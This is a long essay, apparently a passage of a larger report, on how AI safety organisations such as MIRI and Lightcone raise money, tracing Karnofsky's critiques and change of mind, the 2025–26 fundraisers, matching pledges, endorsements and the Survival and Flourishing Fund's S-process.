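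Karnofsky wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's impact in the same way. They should begin with a prior, which is what they would believe about such a project before seeing the estimate, and move away from it only as far as the quality of the evidence allows. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, and the prior is centred on zero, then:

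adjusted value = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the spread (the standard deviation). Suppose an estimate is 100 with an error of 100, and the prior has a spread of 1. The prior variance is 1 and the error variance is 10,000, so the adjusted value is 100 × 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01. With the same prior, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and an estimate of 1 with an error of 1 shrinks to 0.5, so the largest of the three estimates has the lowest adjusted value.

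Many donors thought they were already being cautious because they assumed a 99.99% chance that an estimate was worthless and found that the remaining 0.01% chance still justified a gift. That discount reduces an estimate of a million to 100. Karnofsky's formula reduces the same estimate to 0.000001 if its error is also a million.

The reversal depends on the assumption that the error grows in step with the claim. If the error stays at 100 while the estimate doubles to 200, the adjusted value doubles as well, to 0.02. The assumption is plausible when an estimate comes from multiplying many guesses together, because the mistakes multiply too. The formula also shows the value of improving an estimate. If further research cuts the error from 100 to 10 and the estimate stays at 100, the adjusted value rises about a hundredfold, to 0.99.

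Karnofsky also worried about incentives. If donors ranked charities by estimated value alone, a charity would do best to say it worked on the most valuable problem imaginable and disclose nothing that might lower the estimate. The more GiveWell's staff examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. By the time GiveWell published its follow-up, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, they had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for foreign aid, a field with far more data than AI safety.

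### What the formula leaves open

Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust their estimates, but rejected the bell curve for cases like extinction. A bell curve with a spread of 1 makes a true value of 100 practically impossible, so a rough estimate cannot establish one. But if one project in a thousand is worth 100, the rest are worth nothing, and evaluators mistakenly give a score of 100 to a tenth of the worthless ones, then about one in a hundred high-scoring projects is worth that much. Each high-scoring project therefore has an expected value of about 1, a hundred times what the bell curve gives for the same estimate.

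Karnofsky replied that he found the bell curve more reasonable than Ord did, and that most of his argument didn't depend on it. Neither could prove the other wrong, because working out the right curve would require a record of past attempts to prevent human extinction and their results, and none exists.

Another commenter, Jonah S., objected that charities may differ in value by many powers of ten and that people are bad at noticing such differences by intuition, so a donor who refuses to calculate may choose a good charity over one that is a thousand times better. Amodei mostly sided with Karnofsky. He thought calculations were useful as a check but rarely decisive, because people easily forget how they arrived at a number once it is written down. He also doubted that private donors could do much about distant technologies. The existential risks he took seriously at that point were mainly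 asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

MIRI's side did not reject the principle of shrinking estimates. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, wrote about a closely related problem, the optimizer's curse. When someone compares many options using noisy estimates, the highest score is likely to be too high. A donor searching the world for the most cost-effective charity will always face this problem.

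I would not read the formula as a refutation of giving to AI safety, and Karnofsky did not use it as one.

 It moves attention from the size of the stakes to the quality of the evidence, and his next critique was about that evidence.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) attacked the second and fourth premises. The institute hoped to develop a theory for giving a very powerful AI a "Friendly" goal, meaning one in reasonable harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky supposed that it succeeded, and that 100 of the world's most qualified people checked the argument and found no flaw. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody then switched the system on, because complex plans usually fail without trial and error, which this plan didn't allow.

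Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out routes, scores them and displays the best, but the user decides whether to drive. An agent, by his definition, carries out whatever action scores highest. He saw no reason why a very intelligent system could not remain a tool, which people could then use to help solve the safety problem. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that even a system that only answered questions would need goals to decide what to learn and how to think, but Karnofsky found that argument vague.

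His third objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. He concluded that its theory would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be to increase the risk. That would make the reduction in the table above negative, so a larger stake would make the gift worse.

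On the fourth premise, Karnofsky complained of weak arguments, few impressive endorsements and little effort to test the staff's abilities against measurable goals. Somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of a year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about the cause to put their money in a donor-advised fund earmarked for existential risk and wait for a better organisation. He argued that withholding money would give the institute a reason to improve.

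Muehlhauser conceded much of this. Before publication, he had told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments, he listed changes since September 2011 as evidence that the institute was finally reaching a basic level of organisation. These included a working donor database, a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and several people watching the bank accounts.

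Yudkowsky added that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He pointed out that many of the changes had cost very little and that several came straight from *Nonprofit Kit For Dummies*. He admitted that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside, but said he was now comfortable asking.

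This exchange is awkward for anyone who gave in 2010 because of the expected-value case. By Muehlhauser's own account, the organisation changed between April 2011 and April 2012, although the stakes stayed the same. Outside donors had no good way to detect that change.

### "Even if there's only a tiny chance"

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the institute would be a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff mediocre, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He considered this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can always name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile.

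The institute's leaders also rejected the argument. The term came from MIRI's own circle, and Karnofsky cited comments by Yudkowsky and by Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute, as evidence that they did not accept appeals to tiny chances. He later wrote that for some time he had thought such appeals were his main disagreement with most of MIRI's supporters, even though MIRI itself consistently opposed them. A 2014 *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* seems to have helped convince him that leading people at MIRI made little use of them. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2016, Karnofsky reported that MIRI's key staff expected to give positive reasons for thinking the important scenarios were reasonably likely, with a probability of at least 1% or 10%.

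This reply works for the first premise. A 10% risk is nothing like a magician's threat, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks. It works less well for the fourth. In the optimistic case above, a gift of $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. A voter has similar odds of deciding a national election, and many people still think voting is sensible, because the outcome matters to millions and the odds can be estimated from past elections. A donor to AI safety has no past cases to go on. Such a small effect is acceptable if the gift is a small share of an effort that probably helps, so the donor needs some reason to think the effort helps.

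### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had come to advocate funding AI safety, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, later became its largest funder. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises his reasons, and the longer document sets out the steps.

His most important question had always been why so few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's concerns. In 2012 he assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and he guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular objection to the argument.

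Then Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and none of the researchers he followed used his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

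He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. This method seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, contrary to his earlier guess. His opinion of MIRI's management had improved. He also concluded that no academic field could claim expertise on the risks of advanced AI, so the experts' silence was much weaker evidence than he had supposed.

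None of this required Karnofsky to accept the reasoning he had attacked in 2011. He had said then that he gave more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of evidence supported it, because their errors tend to cancel, and his change of mind seems to fit that description. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his 2016 case for the cause, rated its importance "extremely high", its neglectedness "high" and its tractability, meaning how far work can help, only "reasonable". Even after changing his mind, he gave his lowest rating to tractability, the premise on which the arithmetic depends most.

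### Argument and trust

Karnofsky's story suggests that people can understand the argument for years before it persuades them. He had understood it since 2007, and was moved mostly by how other people received it. *Superintelligence* changed that reception without changing the basic message. Better writing must explain some of the change, but an Oxford philosopher's name and a well-known researcher's agreement probably contributed too. Karnofsky acknowledged that a changing social circle had played a part in his views, though he thought it a minor one.

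The argument on its own can put people off. Bostrom had earlier written a five-page essay concluding that, for a utilitarian, doing the most good comes down to reducing existential risk. When Karnofsky tried this kind of reasoning on friends, they generally found it "crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly", as he recalls in the Open Philanthropy document. Someone who reacts this way won't donate, even though they can't easily refute the argument.

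Some large donors may never have accepted the argument. The institute's 2011 appeal quoted Peter Thiel praising "very talented people" who worked on the right problem with a tiny budget, and calling this a "very leveraged kind of philanthropy". He was judging the team as an investor would. Karnofsky had watched Thiel speak and suspected that he disagreed with the institute's main claims, since he seemed to favour faster innovation in general. Thiel may have given because of the Summit, or to encourage ambitious technology. If so, a fundraiser who copied the institute's pitch because it seemed to work on Thiel would be copying something that did not persuade him.

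Muehlhauser's 2013 survey of larger donors also can't separate the influence of the argument from that of trust in its author. Nearly all of them cited MIRI's mission, which suggests that the argument persuaded them, but most had come to MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing, and people who have enjoyed an author for years tend to trust both his reasoning and his organisation. The survey also left out everyone who read the same posts and gave nothing, so it can't show how often the argument persuades.

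A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) thought the institute could probably raise more money with manipulative techniques. But the institute also wanted to teach people to think more clearly, so the commenter thought it would be hypocritical to depend on donors who didn't think clearly.

The fourth premise is the hardest to assess without trusting someone. A patient reader can work out whether the case that AI is dangerous is sound, but to judge whether a particular team will do useful research next year, a donor has to know the people, rely on somebody who does, or wait for results. The doubts Muehlhauser had as an intern would have been more useful to a donor in 2011 than another calculation of the stakes.

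## What do small organisations do to win individual gifts?

In December 2025, MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which have overlapping supporters, asked the public for money. MIRI wanted $6 million. Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, wanted $2 million to carry on as before and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million. Between them they used most of the methods that small AI safety organisations rely on: a long public account of the work, a budget with thresholds, a deadline, a matching pledge, endorsements, and public credit for donors. Both published enough figures for an outsider to check some of the results.

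### The long public account

Lightcone Infrastructure wrote almost 15,000 words about its year. It had built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress with more than 9 million views. It claimed about 30% of the credit for the scenario, but added that the scenario's writers put its share closer to 15%. It also told donors that the scenario's timelines were too short and that some of the forecasting behind it was confused.

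Admissions like these help donors who can't judge next year's work, because they show how honestly people describe last year's. They don't make the estimates of impact any firmer. Lightcone estimated that buying *AI 2027*'s roughly 10 million page views through online advertising, at about $2 a click, would have cost $20 million, while showing advertisements to the same visitors would have earned about $20,000. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand. Both measure attention, and Lightcone conceded that it was far from obvious whether the attention had made the world safer.

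MIRI had to explain a change of direction to its donors. Until about 2022 it worked mainly on technical research, which many of them had funded. MIRI (2025) told them that it now tried to warn the public and policymakers about the race to build superintelligent AI. Its main evidence was the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to assess the effect with confidence. It also told donors that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

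Very small projects can sometimes show donors exactly what a gift bought. Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview and debate show about extinction risk from AI. According to *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (Shapira, 2026), the show depends almost entirely on its viewers. One viewer's donation let Shapira hire a full-time producer, Ori Nagel. In *Donate to Doom Debates*, he then asked everyone else to help keep Nagel in the job, and explained that he takes no income from the show himself. A donor can watch the next few episodes and decide whether the producer was worth the money, but still won't know whether a better show makes catastrophe less likely.

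### Budgets and thresholds

MIRI set its $6 million fundraising target so that it would have two years of spending in reserve. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so it needed $16 million, or $6 million more than it expected to have. A stretch target of $10 million would let it hire faster and try more projects while still keeping two years of reserves.

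MIRI had enough money to run for about fifteen months even if it received no gifts, so donors were paying for growth and for the confidence to hire. MIRI admitted that it did not yet know whether it would add one or two people to its communications team or many more, which made it hard for donors to tell what an extra $10,000 would do.

Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, gave donors a clearer choice. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $2.4 million to continue on its baseline budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. The baseline budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about thirteen full-time staff, and the expansion budget was $5.1 million for about sixteen. Donors could see that the extra $1 million a year would pay mainly for about three more staff, and decide whether that was worth funding.

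Lightcone's funding thresholds included the amount it needed to survive. It had less than a month of runway when it launched its appeal. Lighthaven had cost about $3.6 million to run in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and had brought in about $3.2 million in rent. Lightcone had spent another $1.7 million in donations on LessWrong and its other projects. It hoped to raise $3 million. With $2 million, it would continue as before, take on another major project and hire one or two people. With $1.4 million, it would mortgage a neighbouring property. With less than that, it expected to shut down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere for LessWrong's archive.

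The previous winter's campaign, for 2025, had also asked for $3 million, because Lightcone had put off one of its $1 million interest payments and now owed two. One donor took this to be the amount Lightcone needed to avoid substantial downsizing. The campaign had raised just over $2 million by the end. Lightcone's backup plan was a loan on the neighbouring property, at a poor rate, but grants from SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund arrived mid-year and made the loan unnecessary.

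| | Campaign for 2025 | Campaign for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | $3M | $3M, of which $2M to continue as before |
| If it fell short | Borrow against the neighbouring property | Below $1.4M, close and sell Lighthaven |
| Raised | Just over $2M by the end of the drive | $1,457,155 on one donation platform by June 2026 |

The last figure comes from the counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's Every.org page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025). It is probably too low, because donors could also give in other ways. If it is accurate, Lightcone raised about $57,000 more than it needed to survive, but over $500,000 less than it needed to operate as usual.

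Lightcone had missed the goal of its first campaign by about $1 million and carried on, so donors who remembered this had some reason to doubt its second warning. But Lightcone could not count on being rescued the same way again. The Infrastructure Fund was changing its leadership and seemed unlikely to give again. Open Philanthropy, once a major funder, had stopped giving because Good Ventures no longer wanted to fund this kind of work.

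Thresholds also make a single gift look more decisive than it usually is. If a drive is equally likely to raise any amount between $1 million and $2 million, and the organisation needs $1.4 million to survive, a $1,000 gift has about a one in 1,000 chance of making the difference. Otherwise, the organisation would survive without the gift or close despite it. The gift may still be worthwhile if the organisation is valuable enough.

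### The last week of December

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser ended at midnight on 31 December, and most of the money came in the final week. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) breaks down the $1,802,437 donors gave, excluding matching funds.

| When | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
| 25 to 30 December | $705,157 | 39% |
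| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |

The deadline surely affected when people gave, but other things could also explain the rush. The American tax year ended the same night, so anyone who wanted a deduction for 2025 had to give by then anyway. The matching pledge also expired at midnight. Supporters could see in the last week that the drive was far behind, which may have moved some of them more than the deadline did. Even if the deadline caused the rush, some of those donors might otherwise have given the same amount in February.

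About 350 people gave to MIRI. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money, roughly $1.12 million, or an average of about $7,200 each. The 195 new donors gave the other 38%, about $685,000, or $3,500 each. MIRI records all anonymous donors as one person, so there were more donors than this and the average gifts were smaller. The typical gift must have been smaller still, because only about fifty people gave around $5,000 or more.

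So MIRI reached new people who gave substantial sums, but it is much less clear what persuaded them. The authors' interviews had drawn millions of views that autumn, and a reader whom the book had convinced might have responded to any appeal, even a badly written one. Others may have followed MIRI for years without giving because it had held no drive since 2019. MIRI reported how its larger donors had found it in 2013, but did not do so for these newcomers. The figures also leave out people who read the appeal and decided against giving.

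MIRI called the 2025 drive its largest ever, which is true only if the match is counted. Excluding the matching funds in MIRI's 2017 total, donors gave about $2.2 million that year, some $400,000 more than in 2025. But they gave three times as much in 2025 as in 2019, when MIRI (2019) had set a goal of $1 million. Cryptocurrency prices may explain part of both differences. They were high in late 2017, and MIRI noted that they were down for much of the last quarter of 2025.

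MIRI aimed to raise $4.4 million from donors, on top of the match, but raised 41% of that.

### The two gifts that followed

In January 2026 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete its $6 million goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. These two gifts totalled about seven times what the 350 donors had given in December.

The $2.9 million gift is good evidence that a public target can attract money. The donor responded to a stated gap after the deadline had passed and the match had run out, so neither can explain the gift. But this is only one donor. If the donor would have filled whatever gap remained, anyone who gave MIRI another $1,000 in December only reduced the January gift by $1,000, though they couldn't have known that at the time.

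MIRI did not explain why Moskovitz gave. The drive may have shown him that MIRI had public support, the book may have impressed him, or the gift may have had little to do with either.

MIRI had raised about $16.3 million over the winter, including the match, and the 350 donors supplied 11% of that total. Together with the $10 million it expected to have in reserve, this would cover more than three years of planned spending. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, but no longer needed to. In early November 2026, the updates listed on its website included no new fundraiser.

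### What a match adds

A matching pledge can appear to double a donor's gift even when the funder would give the same total without it. Suppose a funder has set aside $100,000 for a charity and will hand over all of it by the end of the drive, whether or not donors claim it. A donor gives $1,000, the funder adds $1,000, and the charity announces that it has received $2,000. The charity would have received the funder's $1,000 anyway, so the donor has added only $1,000, the same as with no match.

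If the funder keeps any matching money that donors don't claim, a $1,000 gift does bring the charity $2,000. But the funder would have used the matching $1,000 for something else. If that alternative is 80% as good, moving the money to this charity is worth only $200 to a donor who cares about both.

A pledge can also persuade people to give more than they had planned. The next table compares a pledge with an ordinary grant of $100,000.

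| | Supporters give | Funder gives | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grant | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Pledge, and nobody changes their plans | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Pledge, and supporters give a fifth more | $120,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| Pledge, but supporters have only $60,000 to give | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

In the third case, the charity could report that a $100,000 pledge brought in $120,000 from the public, although the pledge caused only $20,000 of that. In the last case, the charity ends up with $40,000 less than the $160,000 it would have had with an ordinary grant.

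The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began offering such matching pledges in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 29 of them, worth up to $8.83 million, about a quarter of what the fund recommended that year. MIRI's was the largest. Each applicant chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 for every outside dollar. The fund gives extra weight to applicants who ask for part of their money as a pledge, so a charity that avoids the risk in the table's last row may get a smaller grant.

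*Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's terms for matching pledges. An outside gift counts if the money arrives after the fund announces the pledge and before the deadline. It can come from an individual, a foundation or a company, but not from the funder behind the pledge. A charity that doesn't raise enough to claim the whole pledge can claim part of it, as long as it can claim at least $10,000 in a quarter. The charity doesn't have to show that the match persuaded anybody, so a gift counts even if the donor promised it before the pledge existed or never heard of the pledge.

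These rules are easy to apply because SFF doesn't have to guess at anyone's motives. They also let a charity collect the whole pledge by counting gifts that regular supporters were going to make anyway. SFF argues that a $100,000 pledge that attracts another $100,000 does more than a plain grant of $100,000, but this is true only to the extent that the outside money is new.

MIRI's match does seem to have been conditional. It told donors that it would receive the grant only if their gifts matched it. SFF's list shows a pledge of $1,392,000 and an earlier award of $215,000, which seems to have carried the same condition. The two add up to $1,607,000, and MIRI rounded this to $1.6 million in its appeal. (The rounding also explains why its recap gives two totals for the drive, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437.)

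Whether one person's gift released any of the matching money depends on what everyone else gave. By MIRI's final count, donors gave about $195,000 more than it needed to claim the full match, so it could have lost any single gift smaller than that and still claimed the full amount. But this count includes cheques and other payments that MIRI processed in the new year. Its January count was just over $1.6 million, which would make the margin much smaller. On Christmas Eve, MIRI had raised about $500,000, and it looked quite likely to fall short of claiming the full match. A donor who gave then and thought there was a 50% chance of MIRI falling short should have expected each dollar to bring in another 50 cents.

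In the January count, donations came to almost exactly the amount MIRI needed for the full match, and MIRI said many donors had rallied at the end to secure it. These donors seem to have been aiming for the limit, although the drive ended the same night and one total this close could be a coincidence. MIRI could not measure how much the match added because it offered the match to everyone, rather than only to a randomly chosen group of supporters.

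Lightcone's donors had a much weaker financial incentive. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but SFF's funder, Jaan Tallinn, was withholding half of Lightcone's later grants to recover part of what he had contributed to its settlement with the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. A gift of $1,000 therefore brought Lightcone $125 in cash and reduced its debt to Tallinn by $125. Its donors still gave a large fraction of what MIRI's did. A threat of closure may motivate donors as much as a generous match, or Lightcone may have more people who use its services and want to keep them. One comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, though MIRI's 2015 drive had done well with no match.

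Matching gifts can attract first-time donors, as a campaign for another cause shows. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has many listeners in the AI industry, offered to match $250,000 in gifts to FarmKind, which raises money to fight factory farming. His guest, Lewis Bollard of Coefficient Giving, feared that the appeal would fail and quietly arranged for backup donors. Listeners used up the match in less than two days and kept giving while the two men rushed to find more matching donors. The campaign ended with almost $2.5 million, according to Forbes' *Bum umjetne inteligencije stvorio je novu generaciju mladih filantropa*. Bollard estimated that 80% to 90% of the donors had never supported the cause before, and most worked at AI companies. The match gave Patel a reason to ask, but his listeners also trusted him, and he made the case in terms they liked, such as how many chickens a dollar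 would free from cages.

### Endorsements

Most donors can't spend weeks investigating an organisation, so they look for someone who has. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, had been a recommender for SFF three times by 2025. His public guide, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), combined his findings from two rounds and let readers sort organisations by mission, how much funding they needed and how confident he was in them. He warned that he had not had time for serious investigation and had relied heavily on rules of thumb. He advised donors to do their own research if the sum was large for them, and otherwise to spend only as much time checking as the gift justified.

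Lightcone prominently quoted Mowshowitz's verdict. He ranked it first in every category and thought it could make good use of more than ten times its annual cost. He also disclosed that he had long relationships with everyone involved, published on LessWrong and sat on the board of Lightcone's former parent organisation. Donors can allow for those ties more easily than they can notice when two endorsements come from the same person. Mowshowitz was one of the three recommenders on the SFF track that supplied almost all of MIRI's award in 2025, so a donor who treats his guide and SFF's grants as separate endorsements may be counting one opinion twice.

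Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, gave a more careful endorsement. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, based partly on surveys that asked people in the field what had influenced their careers. But people whom LessWrong had put off would be unlikely to appear in such surveys. Rose also guessed that extra money for the forum would lose its effect faster than at many other grantees, because users write most of what appears there. He suggested perhaps three to ten times faster, but called the figure "very made-up". Lightcone quoted his praise in its main text and put the rest of his comments in a collapsed section.

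Lightcone used the same surveys to compare itself with other organisations. It divided the number of times respondents mentioned each organisation by its budget, and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for itself and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. Lightcone called this an abuse of numbers and concluded only that it was competitive, which is about as much as the comparison can support.

The guide's effect on giving is hard to trace, because a donor who read it may well have seen the organisations' own appeals too. In December 2026, Mowshowitz told readers in *Giving Tuesday* that he had not had time to update it. He concentrated instead on the new Lightcone Commons grant rounds. Small donors who relied on his list had only year-old assessments, although the field's funding had multiplied since then.

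### Giving, and refusing, in public

Both organisations thanked their donors by name. MIRI's list for 2025 includes Edwin Evans, who helped fund a donation match in 2010, and Richard Schwall, another of its longest-standing large donors. Lightcone also offered rewards. Donors who gave more than $1,000 got a T-shirt and could claim a place on a leaderboard. They could get a plaque at Lighthaven for $2,000, or their name on a meeting room or gazebo for $20,000.

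In the comments, supporters explained how they chose an amount. One who gave $1,000 in each campaign described nine steps. The donor first dealt with a physical reluctance to part with the money, then considered what the forum had been worth, worried about future emergencies, and imagined waking up to the news that Lighthaven had closed. That last thought raised the figure to between $300 and $500. Trust in the staff raised it to almost $900, and the donor rounded up to $1,000, joking about the T-shirt. The threat of closure plainly mattered to this donor, but it accounted for less than half of the gift.

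Several other donors gave in return for what they had already received. The donor who gave $3,000 chose an amount that would keep LessWrong reasonably well funded if all its users followed the same rule, and thought other charities might make better use of a larger gift. Someone else gave $50 a month for the entertainment. These gifts are more like subscriptions than responses to the expected-value arguments that AI safety organisations usually put to donors. A research group that publishes a few technical papers a year lacks the thousands of users whom an organisation with a website and a building can ask for this kind of gift.

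A public appeal also gives critics an audience. Lightcone reprinted a summary of Mikhail Samin's case against donating to it among its endorsements. He argued that Lightcone might use donors' money in ways the community would reject, that its head, Oliver Habryka, put personal conflicts above shared goals, and that LessWrong cost far less to run than Lightcone spent. Another critic would have supported only Lighthaven, and thought LessWrong drew writers away from independent blogs and encouraged groupthink.

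Someone else asked why six employees cost $1.4 million a year, about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their pay. Lightcone's policy was to pay staff roughly 70% of what they could earn in industry, and it said salaries had drifted below that. Employees can cost this much and still be paid below market rates, since software developers in the San Francisco area are expensive, but a donor who earns much less may not be reassured.

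The objection that cost Lightcone the most came from a donor who had given $100,000 the year before and now gave nothing. The donor still admired LessWrong but had little enthusiasm for campaigns to influence the public, or for Lightcone's work on the website of *Deciding to Win*, a report about reforming the Democratic Party. *Deciding to Win* had asked Lightcone to print a disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not imply support for its other activities, and the donor thought it unwise to do so much for people who would not publicly associate with it. The donor would have preferred most of the team to leave their projects and start something new.

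In the same thread, a couple announced that they had given Lightcone $100,000, about twice their previous gift, because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies than the year before.

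## How do wealthy donors and pooled funds choose among applicants?

The donor who withdrew a $100,000 gift to Lightcone knew the organisation well enough to object to one of its website projects. Someone giving $10 million a year can't know many charities that well. The average grant in SFF's 2025 round was about $390,000, so $10 million would pay for about 26 grants of that size. The donor would have to find that many suitable organisations, understand their work and compare them with all the others that want the money, often while running a company.

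Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to help donors in this position. He says that applicants have strong reasons to oversell themselves, that many of the best grants are small, and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use well. He also says that rich people tend to delegate the choice to relatives or old friends, and that the foundations they set up rarely attract the best evaluators. Habryka was offering an alternative, so he had some reason to exaggerate the faults of the usual arrangements, but his time estimates are useful. He tells donors to allow about 50 hours to pick projects themselves, or about ten to pick evaluators to follow. Donors who bring an evaluator they already trust may need only two or three.

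Wealthy donors also have an incentive to wait for each other to give. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* contrasts this with business, where everyone wants to invest first because early money buys a larger share. If two donors would each rather pay $400,000 than see a project fail, whichever waits longer saves $400,000, and the project may run out of money in the meantime.

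### How the S-process works

The S-process (S for simulation) is a method for dividing the work of judging projects and the cost of funding them. Jaan Tallinn has used it through SFF since 2019, and Lightcone Commons has adapted it for a larger group of funders.

Evaluators first state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant. Suppose an evaluator thinks the first dollar to charity A is worth 10 points, and that the value falls steadily to zero at $500,000. Charity B starts at 6 points and reaches zero at $300,000. If the evaluator has $400,000 to allocate, the software gives A the first $200,000, because the evaluator values each of those dollars more at A than at B. The next dollar is then worth 6 points at either charity. Their values fall at the same rate, so the software divides the remaining $200,000 equally. A ends up with $300,000 and B with $100,000, and another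 dollar would be worth 4 points at either. If the evaluator had only $150,000 to allocate, B would get nothing.

These curves can express the view that a charity is excellent but needs only $200,000, which a yes-or-no vote cannot do. They still work if the budget changes at the last minute.

The evaluators then read each other's notes, argue and revise their numbers. Meanwhile, funders rate the evaluators in much the same way. For example, a funder might follow one evaluator, Alice, until her next suggestion looks no better than the first from another evaluator, Bob, and then divide further money between them. The software combines the two sets of numbers and shows each funder where the money would go. In SFF's 2025 round, Tallinn could still adjust the amounts at the end and make grants that the process had not recommended.

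Lightcone Commons divides the cost of a shared project in proportion to what each funder is giving in that round. If one funder is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a $400,000 project, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get only $200,000, they pay $150,000 and $50,000 of that amount, and the larger funder pays the remaining $200,000.

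The rule favours small funders whose preferences overlap with a large one's. Somebody giving $200,000 alongside somebody giving $10 million would pay $10,000 towards a $510,000 project that both want, and would have $190,000 left for projects that only they like. However, funders may still be tempted to wait. In the $400,000 example, the smaller funder could save $100,000 by concealing its interest in the project and letting the larger funder pay for everything. Lightcone Commons describes its formula as imperfect but good enough. Every funder can also respond when another changes an allocation, and a round ends only once all of them have approved their final grants. They then have two months to pay. If anyone fails to pay, Habryka will exclude them from all later rounds.

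### What the 2025 round funded

SFF's 2025 round had twelve evaluators: six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track (ways to stop AI from concentrating authority) and three on the Fairness Track (ways AI can help people with little power). They recommended 88 grants worth $34.3 million. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of that, or roughly 85%, went to AI and about $2.5 million to biosecurity. The rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. Half of the grants were for $230,000 or less. The largest, just over $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*.

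The totals for each track show how much it matters which evaluators the funder trusts. These are the Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures, with the average per evaluator added.

| Track | Evaluators | Expected | Recommended | Per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $6M–$12M | $15.0M | $2.5M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–$4M | $14.0M | $4.7M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–$4M | $1.8M | $0.6M |

Another $3.6 million was allocated using the average of all twelve evaluators' numbers. The Freedom and Fairness tracks had the same number of evaluators and the same expected budget, but the Freedom evaluators directed almost eight times as much money, most likely because Tallinn found their recommendations more convincing. The difference had little to do with how applicants labelled their projects, since evaluators on every track could recommend any eligible application, and applications flagged only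 for freedom received just $1.1 million.

SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others are not. Thirty of the 88 grants drew all their money from one track. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, received a recommendation of $667,000 even though two or more evaluators publicly opposed the grant.

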